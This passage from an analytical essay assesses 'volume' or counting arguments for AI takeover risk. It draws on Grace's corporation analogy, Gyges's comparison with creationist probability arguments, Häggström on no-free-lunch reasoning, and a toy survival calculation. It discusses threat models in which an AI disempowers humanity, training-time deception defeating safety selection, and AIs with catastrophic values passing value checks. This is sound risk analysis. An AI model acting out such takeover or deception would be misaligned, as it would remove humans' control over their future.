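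Grace replaces the AI systems in the argument with corporations and changes little else. Companies have goals because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company an objective that captures everything people value. A company that only maximized revenue might do well for a time, then gain enough influence to harm society openly. Companies also gain power and resources more easily than individuals do. The same reasoning implies that corporations will probably take control of the future away from humanity. Corporations cause real problems, but people do not generally consider those problems a threat to human existence.

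Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made up of humans, who can restrain them to some extent, and that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. Grace argues that the original argument would then have to mention these differences to apply to AI and not to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that the relevant difference between corporations and AI is mainly power. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, since it employs relatively few people, who share its aims only in part and are hard to coordinate. They expect AI developers to keep building more capable systems until some of those systems could disempower everyone.

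This is a good reply, and it is stronger because companies are made up of people. Employees can refuse an order or report a crime, and managers who expect this have a reason not to give such orders. Employees also need the same air and food as everybody else. These checks would weaken if a company replaced most of its staff with AI systems, so we can infer little about how such a company would behave from the good record of companies run by people.

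*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that corporations are the wrong organizations to look at, because the most powerful organizations should pose the largest risks, and the US and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and caused disasters for many people. Companies may have a better record partly because governments would not let them keep nuclear weapons.

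In the comments, the post's author imagines contact with another Earth that has no organizations larger than a family. If its inhabitants asked whether larger organizations would be safe, the author thinks it would be a mistake to tell them only about our corporations. The author also notes that no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, and is unsure whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it.

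Together, the two records suggest that the danger from an organization depends on its power and on who can stop it, and we can't learn either by counting states. The replies to Grace may well save the broader argument, but they rely on facts about companies, people and AI systems that the volume argument leaves out.

### The comparison with creationism

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments like this one with a common creationist argument against evolution. The creationist counts the possible states of something biological, such as the amino acid sequences of a protein, shows that almost none of them work, and concludes that a working one could not have arisen without a designer.

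Gyges identifies two errors in the argument. The first is leaving out selection. Mutations are random, but evolution is not, because harmful mutations tend to disappear along with the organisms that carry them. Leaving out this step-by-step process is like saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The second error is overlooking how similar working things are to each other. The proteins with which we see red and green are about 96% alike, so one can fairly easily arise from the other, even though either would be extremely unlikely to arise from scratch.

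According to Gyges, the case for inevitable doom from AI makes the same errors. Gyges quotes a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky considers all minds that could be specified in a trillion bits, so that any claim about every such mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky warns about a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. But developers train AI systems on data that mostly comes from people rather than drawing minds at random, and each new system resembles earlier ones that researchers can study. Gyges calls the argument "doom of the gaps" because it uses the size of a space that nobody will ever search as evidence about the small part we inhabit.

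Yudkowsky had already answered this comparison in *Optimization*, where he agreed with creationists that shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit but said they ignore natural selection.

This answer defends the use of counting to measure optimization, which was Yudkowsky's purpose in that post. The volume argument also includes an optimizer, since it assumes a strong one, but it leaves out whatever gives the optimizer its goal. If every ranking of states is equally likely, training and the developers' intentions make no difference. Anyone who tells creationists to look at the process that selects organisms should also look at the process that selects an AI's goals. That process may work badly, but the number of possible goals is not evidence that it does.

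Counting possible AIs can also support the opposite conclusion. *The bullseye framework*, a forum post by a computational physicist, observes that most possible AIs could not take over the world, so one picked at random would probably be unable to do so whatever its goal. Developers do not pick at random. They select for capability, but they also select for behaviour, and would soon reject an AI that screamed profanities at everyone. The post acknowledges the usual response that deception and perverse incentives will defeat the pressure towards safety. People can reasonably disagree about whether selection works less well for goals than for abilities, but answering that question requires evidence about training.

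### The averaging behind the creationist argument

Häggström's paper examines a more mathematical version of the creationist argument, by William Dembski, a leading proponent of intelligent design. Dembski relied on a "no free lunch" theorem that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Let $V$ be a finite set of candidates, such as DNA sequences, and let $S$ be a finite set of scores. There are $|S|^{|V|}$ functions that give each candidate a score. According to the theorem, all search methods that never check the same candidate twice have the same chance, averaged over these functions, of finding a high score within a given number of steps, so none does better than picking candidates blindly.

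Dembski inferred that natural selection can do better than blind search only if the necessary information was already present in the process or in the fitness landscape, the pattern of fitness scores across all possible organisms. He took this as evidence of a designer.

Häggström agrees that blind search is hopeless but shows that averaging equally over all functions assumes every candidate's score is random and independent of the rest. Knowing the scores of a million DNA sequences would then not help predict the score of another, even one that differed from them by a single letter. A baby with one new mutation would be no more likely to be viable than a random string of DNA, which is not true of real organisms.

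In 2009, Dembski returned to the uniform distribution with the engineer Robert Marks. Their paper *Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason and Conservation of Information in Computer Search* bases it on the absence of all prior knowledge about the target and the structure of the search space. The principle in the title is an older name for the principle of indifference. Häggström had already objected to this kind of reasoning. In 2007 The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution, reported a reply to Dembski and Marks under a heading that called the uniform distribution "a model assumption".

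The relabelling derivation of the volume argument makes nearly the same assumption about an AI's ranking of states. It assumes that two states that differ only in the colour of a door are as likely to be far apart in the ranking as any other two. This is as unrealistic for goals as it is for genomes, since almost any goal someone could describe would treat those two states alike.

However, correcting the assumption does not help people as it helps evolution. Similar genomes have similar fitness, so natural selection can gradually produce organisms that work well. Similar states may also have similar ranks for an AI, but this only makes it easier for the AI to find the states it ranks highest. Order in the ranking protects people only if the ranking depends on what happens to them. If an AI ranks states by the number of paperclips in them, its ranking is orderly, but the highest-ranked state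 contains no people.

Gyges accepts something close to this. Some training objectives, such as pure mathematics and perhaps some forms of adversarial training, may have nothing to do with human values. Gyges expects systems trained only on these to learn few traits that resemble human values and to be very hard to guide. A careless developer could therefore cause a catastrophe, but this is a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is inevitable.

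Gyges goes too far, though, by treating Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people would not be an AI's favourite things as another counting argument. That claim depends on whether the AI has a better use for the matter people occupy, so it could be true even if most possible states contained people.

### Limiting the argument to unrelated targets

The best reply to all five cases is that the volume argument applies only to strong optimizers with unrelated targets, not to every process that ends in a rare state. None of the five clearly meets both conditions.

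The rock is not an optimizer, which is enough to separate it from a superintelligence in the March 2026 model, where simple or random behaviour is safe and competence causes the danger. The engineers are competent, but their target is a car that people will want to drive. A corporation is weaker than humanity, and its target is partly related to people because it needs customers to earn revenue. The superintelligence that serves humans is as strong as the argument requires, so only its target excludes it from the argument.

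Natural selection fits the reply less well. By the usual measure it is an extremely strong optimizer, with at least thousands of bits on Häggström's figures. It also had no information about what humans want, because for most of its history there were no humans. A defender can still exclude it, but only by being more precise about strength, because bits alone do not capture two of its limitations. The argument's second premise requires an optimizer that brings about its preferred state from any starting point, whereas natural selection can only modify existing organisms in small steps and may never reach the fittest possible one. It is also inefficient. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it uses vastly more time and material than engineers do.

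Natural selection also shaped what people need, such as oxygen, so the good fit between people and their surroundings is not evidence that an optimizer with an unrelated target would produce a world that suits people who already exist. At most, it suggests that such an optimizer might, given enough time, produce beings suited to its world.

The reply therefore succeeds. None of the known cases is both a strong optimizer in this sense and aimed at an unrelated target, so their harmlessness does not refute the argument, but no past case confirms it either.

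*The bullseye framework* proposes people as another test. It points out that the eight billion people alive today are general intelligences that pose no threat to human existence, and that evolution produced them without any safety researchers. This shows that general intelligence need not come with a wish to conquer the universe. But human goals are usually about other humans, and no single person has had the power to override everyone else, so people do not satisfy the argument's premises either.

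The restriction also leaves out many AIs that people worry about. A system trained on human writing and human feedback will probably have goals related to people in some way, even if those goals are badly wrong. Cross and colleagues study such systems, comparing a check of an AI's values to an exam for medical students. They ask when an AI with catastrophic values could still pass, and their answer depends on how accurate the check is and on what humans value. Noting that most possible goals are unrelated to people is not enough to extend the volume argument to these AIs.

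### The other two baselines on the same cases

The other baselines do better on the five cases, but each has its own difficulty. In the table, each version is used to predict whether the process will produce the good result in the first column, without information about what the process aims at. The version based on reachable outcomes gives them equal weight, while the one based on the default trajectory starts with a forecast of the world without the process.

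| Case and good result | All states | Reachable outcomes | Default trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock: people stay alive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection: complex life | No | No | No prediction |
| Car engineers: a working car | No | No | No prediction |
| A large corporation: people stay alive | No | Yes | No prediction |
| A superintelligence that serves humans: people stay alive | No | Probably not | No prediction |

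The reachable version gives the right answer for the rock, because a rock has no options and the world takes its default course. It probably gives the right answer for the corporation too, since very few of the things a company could do would kill everyone. But a factory could assemble car parts into useless objects in far more ways than into cars, so giving each outcome equal weight wrongly implies that the engineers will fail.

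For natural selection, the answer depends on the time span. After one generation of mutations, most offspring still function because they differ so little from their parents. Over millions of generations, almost all possible sequences of mutations lead to useless DNA if each sequence has the same weight. Selection prevents this in reality, but the count leaves it out. The superintelligence that serves humans has the opposite problem to the corporation. It can reach many more lifeless outcomes, so in the toy world the reachable version gives people a 25% chance of survival, although the AI is certain to keep them alive.

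A defender can remove these wrong answers by applying the reachable count only to unrelated targets, as with the count of all states. Both versions avoid the wrong answers mainly because of this restriction. Without it, counting only reachable outcomes helps with weak processes but fails with capable ones.

### Whether the default version proves too little

The default version gives no wrong answers in the table, mostly because it leaves cases undecided. For the rock, we know that the process changes nothing, so the same forecast holds with or without it. In the other cases, we need to know what the process does. For example, we can't predict whether the engineers' car will start just from knowing what the world would be like without them.

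This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to predict the effects of AI. In the toy world, people survive with probability 0.99 if nobody deploys an AI, whether the AI awaiting deployment would protect everyone or kill everyone. Someone who knows only the default trajectory can measure how bad a disaster would be once it is described, but has no reason to expect one. Marklund and colleagues accepted this when they designed their definition of catastrophe to hold regardless of what a capable agent would do.

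A small calculation shows what is missing. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI in the toy world has an unrelated target and the strength to override the world's default course. If it does, let $u$ be the chance that people survive. If it does not, suppose for simplicity that they survive with the default probability of 0.99. Then

$$P(\text{people survive}) = 0.99(1-p) + up.$$

Counting all states makes $u$ about 0.001, and counting reachable ones makes it 0.25. If $p$ is 10%, the probability that people survive is 89.1% on the first count and 91.6% on the second, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points. If $p$ is 50%, the probabilities are 49.5% and 62%. Raising $p$ from 10% to 50% therefore lowers the probability of survival by at least 29 percentage points, whichever count we use.

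None of the three baselines gives a value for $p$. Estimating $p$ requires knowing how training shapes goals, how capable the system will be and whether anyone could stop it. The count of all states gives a definite prediction by assuming that $p$ is 1, and this definiteness can make it seem more informative than the default trajectory.
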